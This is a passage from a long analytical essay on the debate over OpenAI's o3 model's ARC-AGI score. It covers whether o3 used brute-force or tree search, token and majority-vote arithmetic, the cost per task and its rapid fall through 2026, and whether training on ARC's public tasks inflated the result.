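Others thought the sceptics had lost. The video *o3 - wow*, recorded that night, said the model could be the "final refutation" of the idea that AI was hitting a wall. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, which had built FrontierMath, wrote that AI had hit a wall "and smashed it through". Garrison Lovely, the journalist who writes The Obsolete Newsletter, found it hard to compare o1 and o3, three months apart, and say progress was slowing.

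Those who took o3 as evidence against a wall were right that AI progress as a whole had not stalled, contrary to predictions made in November. But the reports that prompted talk of a wall were about shrinking returns from larger pretraining runs, and o3 did not show that those returns had recovered. Chollet could therefore accept the result and still say that scaling up pretraining was not enough.

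### Missing facts and different standards

Several of these disputes depended on facts that OpenAI had not disclosed. Bennett and Perrier, researchers at the Australian National University and Stanford, argued that o3's underlying language model might be little better than its predecessors, and that the gain might come from extra training in how to choose a chain of thought. In the version of their article that Stuff published, they wrote that "almost everything about o3 remains unknown". They expected o3's release to show whether the model was about as adaptable as an average person.

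The release did not settle this as neatly as they had hoped, because the o3 that outsiders could then test was not the system that had set the record. ARC Prize later explained that OpenAI had tuned the released model for chat and products.

The AI researcher Mikel Bober-Irizar found that language models did much worse on ARC puzzles as the grids got bigger, while people did not. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, o1-mini solved 80% fewer of them. He thought o3 might be the first model that could read grids of the usual size reliably. That would be awkward for both camps, because part of o3's improvement would have come from reading the grids correctly, and part of the earlier models' failure would not have been evidence about reasoning.

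People were applying different standards for AGI, so more disclosure would not have ended the argument over it. Zvi records that a member of OpenAI's preparedness team called o3 AGI in a post and later deleted it. Noam Brown, also at OpenAI, thought people were reading too much into the ARC score, because researchers had often said a benchmark required superintelligence and then been underwhelmed by the system that beat it. The economist Robin Hanson said that AI had already passed dozens of such tests and might pass dozens more before AGI. Zvi replied that few of them had been designed, as ARC was, to be hard to pass without general intelligence.

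## Was o3 a brute-force search?

People used "brute force" to mean at least four different procedures, so whether o3 beat ARC that way depends partly on which one is meant. A small example puzzle from ARC Prize, in which the one coloured cell of a two-by-two grid spreads over the whole grid, is enough to show how they differ.

In blind enumeration, the simplest kind of program search, a computer tries combinations of grid operations in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the puzzle.

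In a guided tree search, a language model writes several possible first steps, such as "the cell moves" and "the colour spreads". An evaluator, often a second neural network, scores each step. The system extends the promising ones and returns to an earlier branch if a line of reasoning goes badly.

A majority vote draws on many samples, each of which starts from scratch without access to the others.

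A model may also write a single long chain of thought. The text might contain a guess that the cell moves, a note that the demonstrations contradict this, and then a guess that the colour spreads. This reads like a search, but no other program scores the guesses or manages the branches.

Developers can combine these procedures, for example by taking a vote over 1,024 long chains. Computer scientists usually reserve the term "brute force" for blind enumeration, but people also apply it to Deep Blue, which scored huge numbers of chess positions with a formula its programmers had written. These two uses of the term caused some confusion about o3. Chollet denied that o3's score came from brute force alone and suggested that it used a guided tree search. Willison wrote that this account reminded him of how a brute-force chess computer might work.

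### Chollet's conjecture and Lambert's reply

Chollet conjectured that o3 searched like AlphaZero, which chooses a move by exploring many continuations from the current position. A neural network estimates how good each resulting position is, and the program spends more of its time on the moves with the best estimates. In o3, Chollet suggested, a partly written chain of thought took the place of the board position. He thought o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on one puzzle because it had to explore an enormous number of paths and back out of the bad ones. ARC Prize also noted that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, had hinted in 2023 that his company was researching the idea, though that is weak evidence of what OpenAI had built.

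Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI who writes Interconnects, called the references to tree search "misguided, but understandable". He thought o1 and o3 could be "just the forward passes from one language model". A forward pass is one run of the network, which produces one token, so he meant that o3 might write its answers the same way as any other language model. OpenAI had announced o3 only about three months after o1, and he found it simplest to assume that the company had scaled up the same design and training.

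Lambert had once held a view closer to Chollet's. After o1 came out, he proposed that OpenAI rewarded each reasoning step in training and used a verifier to choose between possible next steps when answering. A few weeks before the o3 announcement, he argued the opposite in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). Reinforcement learning is itself a kind of search through ways of solving the practice problems, so on this view most of the searching is over before a user asks anything. Lambert also doubted that anyone could easily run an AlphaZero-style search on language, where it is unclear how to produce one reasoning step at a time, branch, and check each branch reliably.

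Lambert still had to explain OpenAI's chart of o1's accuracy rising with test-time compute, which seemed to show that the company could adjust how much the model searched. He described how to produce such a chart without search, by sampling many answers to every question, grouping them by how long their chains of thought happened to be, and plotting each group's accuracy. The chart is therefore not evidence of tree search. This does not establish that OpenAI made the chart this way, and Lambert did not claim to know.

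### What the token counts show

The figure of about 56,000 tokens per sample comes from dividing ARC Prize's semi-private totals by the number of tasks and samples:

- Lower setting: 33.5 million ÷ (100 × 6) ≈ 55,800 tokens per sample
- Upper setting: 5.7 billion ÷ (100 × 1,024) ≈ 55,700 tokens per sample

The upper setting's 57 million tokens per puzzle, which Chollet took as a sign of a vast search, are therefore what one would expect from 1,024 separate attempts. Lambert had already made a similar estimate from the price. At o1's rates, the cost of a puzzle implied about 80 million tokens, which is far too many for a single stream of text but works out to about 78,000 per response across 1,024 responses. He corrected this to about 55,000 after seeing the published totals.

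That is a plausible length for a single chain of thought. ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) reports that o1 at its high setting averaged 22,000 tokens per task without search, so an o3 sample was about two and a half times as long.

The totals don't show how the model arranged the tokens within a sample. A single chain of 56,000 tokens would give the same count as eight branches of 7,000 tokens, seven of them discarded. The calculation rules out that OpenAI reached the higher score by searching more deeply in each attempt, but every attempt at both settings could still have contained a search of fixed size. Mike Knoop kept this possibility open in the January analysis, where he distinguished search over individual steps from sampling of whole chains and listed o3-preview as using both. He offered no direct evidence for the search over steps, and wrote that OpenAI's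 secrecy forced ARC Prize to rely on speculation.

The public tasks fit this pattern less well. Dividing total tokens by the number of samples gives about 46,000 tokens per sample at the lower setting and 23,000 at the upper one, and ARC Prize does not explain the drop in its report. If the upper run used 512 samples per task, its figure would almost exactly match the lower one, so the listed 1,024 may be a mistake for that run, though this is a guess. Either way, the extra spending did not produce longer attempts.

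ARC Prize's timings also suggest that o3's samples were independent. On the semi-private tasks, the upper setting used 171 times as many samples as the lower one but took only about 11 times as long per puzzle (13.8 minutes versus 1.3), so OpenAI must have run many samples at once. This is easier with independent samples than in a tree search, where earlier scores decide which branch to explore next.

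### How a majority vote works and when it fails

Suppose each sample has a 30% chance of producing the correct grid, and the wrong samples nearly all produce different grids. Out of 1,024 samples, about 307 will agree on the correct grid, while each wrong grid will get a handful of votes at most. The correct grid wins the vote easily, even though about 70% of the samples are wrong.

Six samples are much less reliable. If all the wrong grids differ, the correct one needs at least two votes to win outright, and the chance of that is

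1 − 0.7⁶ − 6 × 0.3 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 58%.

Now suppose that one mistake leads to the same wrong grid in 35% of samples. Out of 1,024 votes, the wrong grid gets about 358 and the correct grid about 307. Random variation puts the correct grid ahead only about 2% of the time. With six samples, the correct grid comes out ahead about 34% of the time, because luck matters more in a small vote. As the number of samples grows, that chance falls towards zero, so taking more samples can't fix the problem. ARC's second attempt helps a little, because a system that submits its two most frequent grids can still be right when one wrong grid is more common than the correct one, but not when two are.

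A vote over 1,024 samples is therefore very different from 1,024 guesses at the answer. Researchers use "pass@k" for the probability that at least one of *k* samples is correct. In the 30% example, pass@6 is 88%, but someone would still have to recognise the correct grid among the six. Lambert at first used "pass@" for o3's result, then corrected it to a majority vote.

A brute-force program that drew random grids would eventually draw the right one, but it would practically never draw it more often than any other. The correct answer can win a large vote only if it is already the model's most likely answer, and extra samples only make its lead easier to see. On the tasks that o3 solved with 1,024 samples but missed with six, it probably favoured the correct grid too weakly for six samples to reveal it.

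All this assumes that OpenAI used a majority vote. ARC Prize's report gives the number of samples but doesn't explain how OpenAI chose between them. Lambert and Mitchell inferred a vote, and OpenAI's past practice supports that inference. Its launch charts for o1 showed the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 samples next to that of a single attempt. Lambert also cited the research firm SemiAnalysis, which had reported that o1 Pro picks the most common of several parallel answers.

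### A thousand samples against 100 million programs

At its upper setting, o3 used about 1,000 samples per task, compared with the 100 million programs per task that ARC Prize had estimated in its September 2024 article on o1. It scored 76% with only six samples per task.

Counting samples understates how many candidate rules o3 tried, because a long chain of thought can consider and reject many of them. But even if every 500 tokens contained a new candidate, the 57 million tokens per puzzle would hold only about 114,000, roughly a thousandth of the 100 million estimated for guesses as good as GPT-4o's. A blind search would need more than 100 million. So whatever happened inside a sample, o3 was not enumerating programs blindly.

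ARC Prize had suggested a stricter standard in the same September article. A system that eventually finds the right answer might appear intelligent, it wrote, "but not if it needs 100 guesses first". People look at a puzzle, see a few possible solutions, and check those. The run with 1,024 samples does badly by this standard, though voting is not quite guessing. The run with six samples does fairly well, and it accounts for most of o3's score.

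Mitchell posted on Bluesky that "solving these tasks by brute-force compute defeats the original purpose", with the thousand samples in mind. She later wrote in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* that this terminology "wasn't great", because the underlying language model generates each chain in an intelligent way. She preferred "heuristic search", in which a trained network makes good but imperfect suggestions about where to look. She did not take sides between Chollet and Lambert, and her new term is broad enough to fit both accounts. She kept her objection to the amount of computation, which applies whatever the method is called.

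Chollet still thought the result was significant, but he described it more modestly in a Bluesky post on 6 January 2025. He called ARC-AGI-1 the simplest possible test of fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He wrote that a system that passes it has "non-zero fluid intelligence" and more than memorized skill, but that passing reveals little about how intelligent the system is. His argument holds whether or not o3 ran a tree search, because it rests on the score and on the puzzles being new. Enumeration could already solve about half of ARC, and the argument would be weaker if o3 had solved only those puzzles, but both of its scores were well above that level.

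### What OpenAI said about the mechanism

Nat McAleese's description of o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning supports Lambert's view. According to The Decoder, he also compared its training with that of AlphaGo, which improved by playing countless simulated games with a clear goal. Subbarao Kambhampati also thought o1 probably used reinforcement learning similar to AlphaGo's, according to the summary of a Machine Learning Street Talk podcast episode, *Subbarao Kambhampati* (2025). AlphaGo also searched at every move, but OpenAI could have borrowed the training method without the search, so the comparison is compatible with o3 writing one chain of thought at a time.

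OpenAI's *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models*, published in February 2025, gives more detail. It compares o3 with o1-ioi, a version of o1 tuned for the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. For each part of a problem, o1-ioi wrote 10,000 programs. A selection system built by engineers then grouped programs that behaved alike on test inputs, scored the groups, and submitted up to 50 programs per problem. This earned 213 points. Fifty random submissions would have earned about 156, and a gold medal needed about 360.

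An early version of o3 earned 396 points on the same problems, also with 50 submissions. OpenAI took 1,024 samples per problem and submitted the 50 on which the model had spent the most computation. AlphaCode, an older DeepMind system, had needed up to a million candidates per problem. As with ARC, a better model needed far fewer candidates and a much simpler way to choose between them.

The paper also shows that o3 could check its work within a single sample. On problems where answers were hard to verify, it often wrote a second program that was slow but simple, ran both, and compared the results. OpenAI's researchers call such a program a brute-force solution, so o3 did use brute force in the narrow sense that it was one step in its chain of thought. They report that this habit emerged from reinforcement learning and that nobody designed it. This is good evidence that a model can propose,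 test and revise solutions within one long chain of thought, without the separate evaluator Chollet had imagined. It is less direct evidence about ARC, because the paper covers programming, where o3 could run its code.

Outside researchers later showed that large-scale sampling does not require a special model. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) generated many programs with gpt-oss-120b, a model anyone can download, then grouped and ranked them much as OpenAI had done for o1-ioi. They reached a gold-medal score on the 2025 IOI. A high sample count therefore does not show that a model runs a tree search internally. DeepSeek's R1 had already made Lambert's account more plausible by matching o1's lower ARC scores without tree search.

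ARC Prize remained unsure whether o3 used search. After testing the released model in April 2025, it reported that o3 scored 53% on ARC-AGI-1, whereas systems that write a single chain of thought tended to level off at about 30%. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) suggests that OpenAI might be using some advanced form of sampling, but calls this "speculative". The gap is weak evidence for a hidden search, because better training could also have raised the score a single chain can reach.

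## The cost-per-task objection, 2024 to 2026

Some critics accepted o3's score but objected to its cost. Their objection applied whether or not o3 searched internally, because OpenAI had to generate all 1,024 samples either way. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task to solve ARC puzzles, and noted that a person uses only a few cents' worth of energy on each. It first estimated that o3-preview cost about $20 per task at the lower setting. At the same rate, the upper setting would have cost more than $3,000 per task.

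The simplest version of the objection was commercial. Marcus called o3 "insanely expensive". He had seen one estimate that each call might cost $1,000, and another that the most accurate version cost about 1,000 times as much as workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. He didn't vouch for either figure, and he added "at least for now". He questioned spending a quarter of a trillion dollars on something 1,000 times as expensive as an average person, and noted that even if the price fell a thousandfold, it would still be less accurate than science graduates.

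Marcus's multiple is about right for the upper setting, where o3-preview cost 700 to 900 times what ARC Prize had paid people, depending on the estimate. But in December 2024 the model could already get most of its top score at the lower setting, where it scored 76% and cost only four or five times as much as a person.

Other versions of the objection would still apply if prices fell. By Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency, a system that writes 57 million tokens to solve a puzzle looks less intelligent than its score suggests. If each further gain takes several times as much computation as the last, the gains have to stop when the money or the chips run out.

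### Why the price of one test kept changing

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so its price was unknown. ARC Prize estimated the cost by multiplying the number of tokens by an assumed price per million tokens, which it changed twice. On the semi-private tasks, o3-preview generated 335,000 tokens per task at the lower setting and 57 million at the higher one.

| Estimate from | Price per million tokens | Lower setting, per task | Upper setting, per task |
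|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $60 | $20 | $3,420 |
| March 2025 | $600 (o1-pro) | $201 | $34,200 |
| December 2025 | $80 (o3-pro) | $27 | $4,560 |

The original cost of $6,677 for the lower-compute run on the public set works out to about $60 per million tokens. ARC Prize at first gave no price for the higher-compute setting. Simon Willison estimated that the higher-compute public run cost about $1.15 million by multiplying $6,677 by 172, the stated ratio of computation between the two settings. At $60 per million tokens, the token total for that run implies about $570,000, half of Willison's estimate.

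ARC Prize raised its o3 cost estimate in March after noticing that OpenAI was charging ten times that estimate for o1-pro, a weaker model. It used the o1-pro price until OpenAI published an actual price for o3. In December 2025, ARC Prize switched to the price of o3-pro.

ARC Prize seems to have missed one row of its table in the last change. The table still lists the lower-setting public run at $66,772, ten times the original figure. That works out to $600 per million tokens, while the other three rows use $80. At $80, the run would cost $8,880, or $22 per task instead of the listed $167. The two lower-setting runs would then cost $11,560 together, slightly more than the $10,000 limit under which o3-preview had qualified for the leaderboard.

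None of these changes affected what o3-preview did. Token counts are better than prices for comparing it with later systems, because a price also depends on the seller's margin and the date.

### Ord's charts and his forecast

Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, made the most careful argument about cost in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025). The usual chart of Moore's law has a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line means exponential growth in the number of transistors. OpenAI's chart for o1 and ARC Prize's chart for o3 instead put computation or cost on a logarithmic horizontal axis, so a straight line hides a steep rise in cost. Between o3-preview's two settings, accuracy rose by only about 1.6 percentage points per doubling of tokens.

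Ord called exponentially rising cost "the characteristic signature of brute force", though he did not conclude that o1 or o3 used it. He compared o1's curve with those in *Large Language Monkeys*, a 2024 paper that ran ordinary language models up to thousands of times per problem and kept the best answer. Those curves were about as straight as o1's between 20% and 80% accuracy. ARC Prize had made a similar comparison in September, using Greenblatt's experiment. Ord guessed that o1 did better than repeated sampling, and complained that OpenAI had not published enough to show it.

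A new model that does the same work for a third of the price moves the whole line to the left, which Ord considered only a modest improvement when costs are exponential. He would be more impressed by a steeper line, or by one that flattens out at a higher score. Showing either would require tests of old and new models at the same cost, and ARC Prize's chart had none. The lower setting of o3-preview used more than ten times as much computation as o1's low setting, and its upper setting used more than 1,000 times as much.

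Ord's best guess was that an AI system would beat 88% at human cost in "less than 6 years". He took Epoch AI's estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result about threefold a year, and assumed that computation gets about 1.4 times cheaper each year. Together these lower costs about fourfold a year. He put o3's upper setting at $3,000 per task and a person at $3, a thousandfold gap that would take about five years to close at that rate (4⁵ is 1,024). He argued that OpenAI had in effect previewed 2030, and that anyone who read o3 as three months of progress since o1 would overestimate what came next.

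Ord (2025) returned to the subject in a thread on 2 April, after ARC Prize had raised its estimate of o3-preview's price tenfold. Many people had told him that the price would soon fall. He argued that at the new price, o3-preview was barely above the trend line of the o1 models, and that its training on ARC puzzles could explain the difference. He also calculated that at the upper setting it had generated about 43 million words per puzzle, roughly the length of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, for puzzles that his ten-year-old could solve in about four minutes. His word count still holds, but his trend-line comparison depended on the o1-pro price and became much weaker when ARC Prize later cut its estimate.

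Ord objected to expensive results, but in the same thread he praised o3-mini, a smaller model that used a thousandth of the computation and clearly beat the o1 trend. He later said the released o3 achieved about half of the preview's gain over o1 at a much lower cost.

### What a good score cost later

The cost per task on ARC-AGI-1 fell much faster than Ord expected. A forum post, *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025), gives costs for Grok 4 Fast and Google's two Gemini 3 systems. In early 2026, ARC Prize verified a score of 98% for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at $0.52 per task.

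| System | Date | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, lower setting | December 2024 | 75.7% | $20–27 |
| o3-preview, upper setting | December 2024 | 87.5% | $3,420–4,560 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 48.5% | $0.03 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 75% | $0.49 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | November 2025 | 87.5% | about $44 (presumed) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | early 2026 | 98% | $0.52 |

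(The ranges for o3-preview leave out the o1-pro estimate.)

Gemini 3 Pro roughly matched o3-preview's lower setting 11 months later, at a fortieth to a fiftieth of the price. A fourfold annual fall would have cut the price only from $20 to about $5.60 over those months. Gemini 3.1 Pro then beat the 88% mark a little over a year after Ord's essay, at about a tenth of what ARC Prize had paid people. Ord's forecast of "less than 6 years" was literally correct, but his underlying estimate of five years was far too long.

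Most of the saving came from writing less. AnotherWrapper (2026), a site that lists scores and prices, gives $15 per million output tokens for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so $0.52 buys at most about 35,000 tokens. That is less than a single o3-preview sample, which averaged 56,000, and it makes a large majority vote impossible. Compared with o3-preview's upper setting at the $80 price, Gemini 3.1 Pro used about 1,600 times fewer tokens, and each one cost about five times less. (Its price may have been slightly different on the day of the test.)

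How far the cost per task appears to have fallen depends heavily on the starting point. *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a December 2025 article on GPT-5.2, called the model's gains in computational efficiency "stark" and used $4,500 per task for 88% as the price a year earlier. Nobody trying to save money would have taken 1,024 samples to gain 12 points, so the lower setting is a fairer baseline. Measured from that setting, the cost still fell about fiftyfold by early 2026, while the score rose 22 points.

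Companies may also have moved some of the cost from the test into training. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning matched numbers to the correct ARC colours, although the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC. In his review of the year for ARC Prize (2025), Mike Knoop took this as strong evidence that the training data included a lot of ARC material, but he could not tell how much that material had helped. Moving cost into training would not matter to a customer, but it would affect any claim that the newer models reason more efficiently.

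The commercial objection has therefore failed on ARC-AGI-1. Marcus's fallback argument has failed there too, because a score of 98% is level with the two people who tried the comparable private tasks, though his wider doubt about versatility is a separate question. In its December 2024 report, ARC Prize warned that costs would probably fall a lot over the next few months and years, and told readers to plan for competition with human work "within a fairly short timeline".

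By July 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was scoring above 90% on both ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, at a cost that The Algorithmic Bridge's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* called "negligible". AnotherWrapper's list for November has three models tied at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1. One of them, Gemini 3.8 Flash, costs $3.75 per million output tokens, while the other two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5, cost $50. The list does not include the cost per task, so Flash was not necessarily the cheapest of the three to run.

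### Is an expensive answer a less intelligent one?

ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* plots scores against cost and explains that true intelligence includes solving problems "efficiently with minimal resources". Chollet's 2019 paper, which defines intelligence in similar terms, was mainly about the efficient use of experience, a different resource from money or computation. With 1,024 samples, o3-preview used far more computation than with six, but it saw the same few demonstration grids and so had no more experience of the puzzle. ARC Prize made the same distinction in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, where it separated the computation a system uses from the number of actions it needs to learn a game.

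Dollars are an especially awkward measure of intelligence. The $5 that ARC Prize paid a person reflects what people can earn elsewhere, and doubling it would not have changed o3's ability. When ARC Prize began reporting cost, it called the measure only "a solid starting point".

The efficiency objection still has merit when it concerns wasted work. Knoop described a puzzle that Gemini 3 Pro solved with 96 reasoning tokens and Gemini 3 Deep Think solved with 138,000. He also reported that longer reasoning modes tend to use more tokens even when a puzzle does not need them.

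Knoop argued in December 2025 that the remaining accuracy gap on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 was mostly an engineering problem, while closing the efficiency gap would take new scientific ideas. The cheap high scores of 2026 are evidence against his claim about efficiency, unless the companies had found such ideas and kept them secret. Chollet's standard is harder to apply to these systems because it requires knowing how much ARC-like practice a model had before the test. The cost per task doesn't account for that practice, since a company pays for training once and spreads the expense over every question its customers ask.

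### The price of the best available result

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of achieving a given benchmark score fell about five- to tenfold a year, while the price of running the best model of the day rose between three- and eighteenfold. They multiplied the number of tokens that models used on three benchmarks by the lowest prices available between April 2024 and November 2025. The benchmarks covered graduate-level science (GPQA-Diamond), competition mathematics (AIME) and software repair (SWE-bench Verified).

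In their example, computation gets ten times cheaper but the next percentage point takes 100 times as much of it, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

Gundlach and colleagues also estimated how much progress came from higher spending. On the science questions, among models that offered the best score for their price, the rate of improvement fell by about half when they held cost constant. The effect was much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Holding cost constant made no difference to the trend among the seven models that set records on the science questions, but the evidence on record-setting models is thin because each benchmark had only five to seven of them.

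Estimates of how fast prices fell vary widely with the method. Epoch AI tracked the cheapest model to reach a fixed score and found that the price per token fell between 9- and 900-fold a year. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* also counts the tokens used and estimates a fall of roughly five- to tenfold a year. In its example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million tokens in April 2025 and 5 million that December, at about a third of the cost. ARC-AGI-1 prices fell faster than this, so they are a poor guide to how fast prices will fall elsewhere.

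Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, found that list prices per token across the whole market, adjusted for capability, fell about 40% a year between January 2025 and July 2026. Almost all of this decline occurred because new models were better and cost about the same per token as old ones. His token counts came from a single measurement in the summer of 2026, and his estimates of the price per completed task were all compatible with either a rise or a fall, so the study neither confirms nor refutes the rise that Gundlach and colleagues found. He cites an estimate by Emberson and Roodman that the lowest price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen by a factor of about 13 each year since 2023.

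More recent evidence comes from *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks they work on for up to several hours. GPT-6 Astra solved the largest share of tasks, but at by far the highest cost. It cost $838 for each task solved, against $19 for Hunyuan hy4, the cheapest model by this measure. Most of the $838 went on failed attempts, since the tasks Astra solved cost an average of $101 each and those it failed cost $664. A system that stopped failing attempts early would therefore be much cheaper, even if it were no more capable. These figures can't show whether Astra was poor value without the cost of human labour on the same tasks.

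Ord has kept to the broader argument. He told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that halving a language model's remaining error takes about a million times as much training computation, which corresponds to error falling as *C*^(−0.05), where *C* is the computation. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), he wrote that steady gains were coming from exponentially growing inputs, which "can't continue forever" and might be hiding basic faults in how the models learn. In a reply in *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, he said he expected only a bit of a slowdown in 2026. His concern was exploding costs, which might hardly show on a benchmark that doesn't measure them.

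This version of the objection still stands, although it doesn't predict when spending growth will have to stop. Spending cannot grow several-fold every year indefinitely, and a chart of record scores alone will not show how much of the progress came from larger budgets. But the cost of matching a record score falls quickly. At the rates Gundlach and colleagues measured, falling prices would reverse even an eighteenfold increase in less than two years. On competition mathematics, they found that $0.10 bought about the same performance as $1.00 had three months earlier.

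## Was o3 trained for the test?

Critics also asked how much of o3-preview's score came from preparation. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of ARC's public training set, about 300 of the 400 tasks, as ARC Prize disclosed in a note below its table of results. ARC Prize did not test a version without this training, and OpenAI gave no details of how it had used the tasks. (In April 2025 ARC Prize wrote that OpenAI had used 75% of "the ARC-AGI-1 dataset". Taken literally, that would be 750 tasks and would have to include hundreds from the evaluation sets. The December wording is more specific, so the later phrase is probably just loose.)

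"Training for the test" can mean several things, and some are much worse than others.

There is no evidence that OpenAI trained o3 on the answers to the test itself, which would be the most serious form of training for the test. ARC Prize had used the semi-private puzzles to test GPT-4o and o1, so OpenAI's servers had handled them before December. But testing a model only requires sending it the demonstrations and the test input, not the answer.

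Training on published practice tasks is what OpenAI acknowledged.

A company can also create imitations of a benchmark's tasks and train on those. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote about the industry in general in December 2025 that teams at AI companies "inevitably" build training material close to the benchmarks. Yarrow Bouchard quotes him in the comments on a forum post, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* (2025). Melanie Mitchell thought o3 probably hadn't been trained on artificial ARC data, but said she wasn't certain.

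A company that has trained several versions of a model can also show the public whichever one scores best. OpenAI presented a version of o3 that it never released, but there is no public evidence that it picked that version for its ARC score. Such suspicions grew after Meta released Llama 4, which Bouchard calls the most egregious public case of a company inflating its benchmark results.

A similar complaint arose in January 2025, when the public learned that OpenAI had had access to problems from FrontierMath, the mathematics benchmark on which it had reported a score of 25% for o3. Access does not prove that OpenAI trained on the problems, but it makes a high score harder to interpret.

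### What 300 practice tasks could teach

Gary Marcus objected mainly that there was still no solid test of o3 without the ARC training. In his *o3 “ARC AGI” postmortem megathread*, he wrote that such a test would have been the fairer comparison with people. He also complained that Chollet and OpenAI had made clear only after the live stream that o3 was not AGI.

The forum post *ARC-AGI is a genuine AGI test but o3 cheated :(* went further. It guessed that most of o3's performance came from the ARC data, because OpenAI would surely have published the score of a version not trained on that data if it had been just as good. The missing score is weak evidence, since OpenAI published very little about o3. The post also argued that the training had turned ARC into another test of memorized rules.

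The usual reply is that the training set is meant for training. Mitchell explains that ARC's organisers encourage researchers to use those tasks to learn which concepts the puzzles involve. Contestants had trained on them all year. OpenAI broke no rule, so it is wrong to say it cheated.

But this reply doesn't address Marcus's question about what the score means. A person can solve the puzzles after a short introduction, without studying 300 worked examples. If o3 needed those examples and people don't, their scores measure different things. Mitchell also wondered in a footnote whether o3 could do as well without the extra training.

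Each evaluation task has its own rule, so a model can't pass by recalling the answers to the training tasks. But it could still learn from them that a zero usually means an empty cell, that the rules tend to involve objects and symmetry, and that the simplest rule that fits is usually the intended one. It could also practise reading and writing large grids of digits. Some of this is familiarity with the format, which human solvers get from seeing a coloured picture, and the rest is knowledge of how the puzzles' designer thinks.

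### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public on 16 April 2025 and confirmed to ARC Prize that this version was a different model from the one tested in December. ARC Prize ran it and a smaller model, o4-mini, on the same 100 semi-private tasks at three levels of reasoning effort.

| Model | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 41% | 53% | 82% of the 37 tasks it answered |
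| o4-mini | 21% | 42% | 89% of the 29 tasks it answered |

At high effort, both models failed to respond or ran out of time on most tasks. ARC Prize left these results off its leaderboard because the tasks the models answered were not a random sample. The models answered easier puzzles sooner, and the unanswered puzzles tended to be ones that weaker models also failed. High-effort o3 solved about 30 puzzles, so its score on all 100 could have been anywhere from 30% to 93%. At medium effort, o3 answered 93 puzzles and ARC Prize counted the other seven as wrong, so its true score is between 53% and 60%.

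The medium score was 23 points below o3-preview's score at its lower setting. OpenAI said it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, but other differences between the models might also have lowered the score. The released model could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it could not use as much computation per question as the preview. The gap might also understate the effect of the ARC training, because the released model had probably picked up some ARC material from the public internet, as ARC Prize pointed out. To measure the effect, OpenAI would have had to train the same model with and without the 300 tasks and test both with the same computation.

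The released model's score is evidence against the stronger charge that o3 had mostly memorized ARC's rules. OpenAI says this model was not trained directly on ARC, and it solved 53% of the puzzles at medium effort, compared with 32% for o1 at high effort. Some of the improvement over o1 must have come from something other than ARC training. It is still unknown how much of the preview's lead over the released model came from that training.

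### Large grids and hard puzzles

Mitchell had asked the deeper question of whether o3 solved the puzzles using the concepts people use. One way to investigate this is to look at the puzzles o3 failed.

Mikel Bober-Irizar's *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI* presents evidence that models struggle with large grids. It sorts the 400 public tasks by the total number of cells in each task's demonstration grids. Models before o3 did well on the smallest tasks but struggled once the total passed about 512 cells. For o3 the limit was perhaps 4,096. Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,000 cells, so a modest improvement in handling large grids could bring most of the benchmark within a model's reach at once.

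The online workers in the New York University study found some puzzles much harder than others, but the difficulty did not depend on grid size. o3 did better than the average worker on small puzzles and worse on the largest ones.

The likely cause is that a language model receives the puzzle as a long string of digits, one row after another, while a person sees a picture. Two cells that touch vertically in the picture can be 60 tokens apart in the string. *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), a blog post, prints a puzzle in this form and says most people probably couldn't solve it. The model must also write its answer as a string, up to about 1,800 tokens long, without skipping a row. Bober-Irizar found several cases in which o3 clearly had the right idea but produced a grid of the wrong size or left out a row.

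He tested this explanation on o1-mini because he had no access to o3. He duplicated every row and column of a puzzle, which makes the grid four times as large and leaves the rule essentially unchanged. He started with 57 tasks that o1-mini had solved for ARC Prize. On a second try it solved 39 of them, and it solved only 8 of those 39 after he enlarged them. Chance alone can't explain the drop, because o1-mini had solved 68% of the 57 tasks again at their original size. If size made no difference, it should have solved at least 26 or so of the 39.

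Bober-Irizar's result also suggests that o3's 300 practice tasks could have raised its score a lot by training it to handle long strings of digits, without teaching it any new rules. This is only a guess, and the experiment on o1-mini does not show how enlarged grids would have affected o3.

Bober-Irizar asked whether models' trouble with large grids is a fault of the benchmark or of the models, since a generally intelligent system should be able to handle an awkward format. The reason for a failure doesn't matter to a customer who needs the right answer, but a critic who cites ARC failures as evidence that models cannot form abstract rules has to show that the models could read the grids.

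### Right grids and unintended rules

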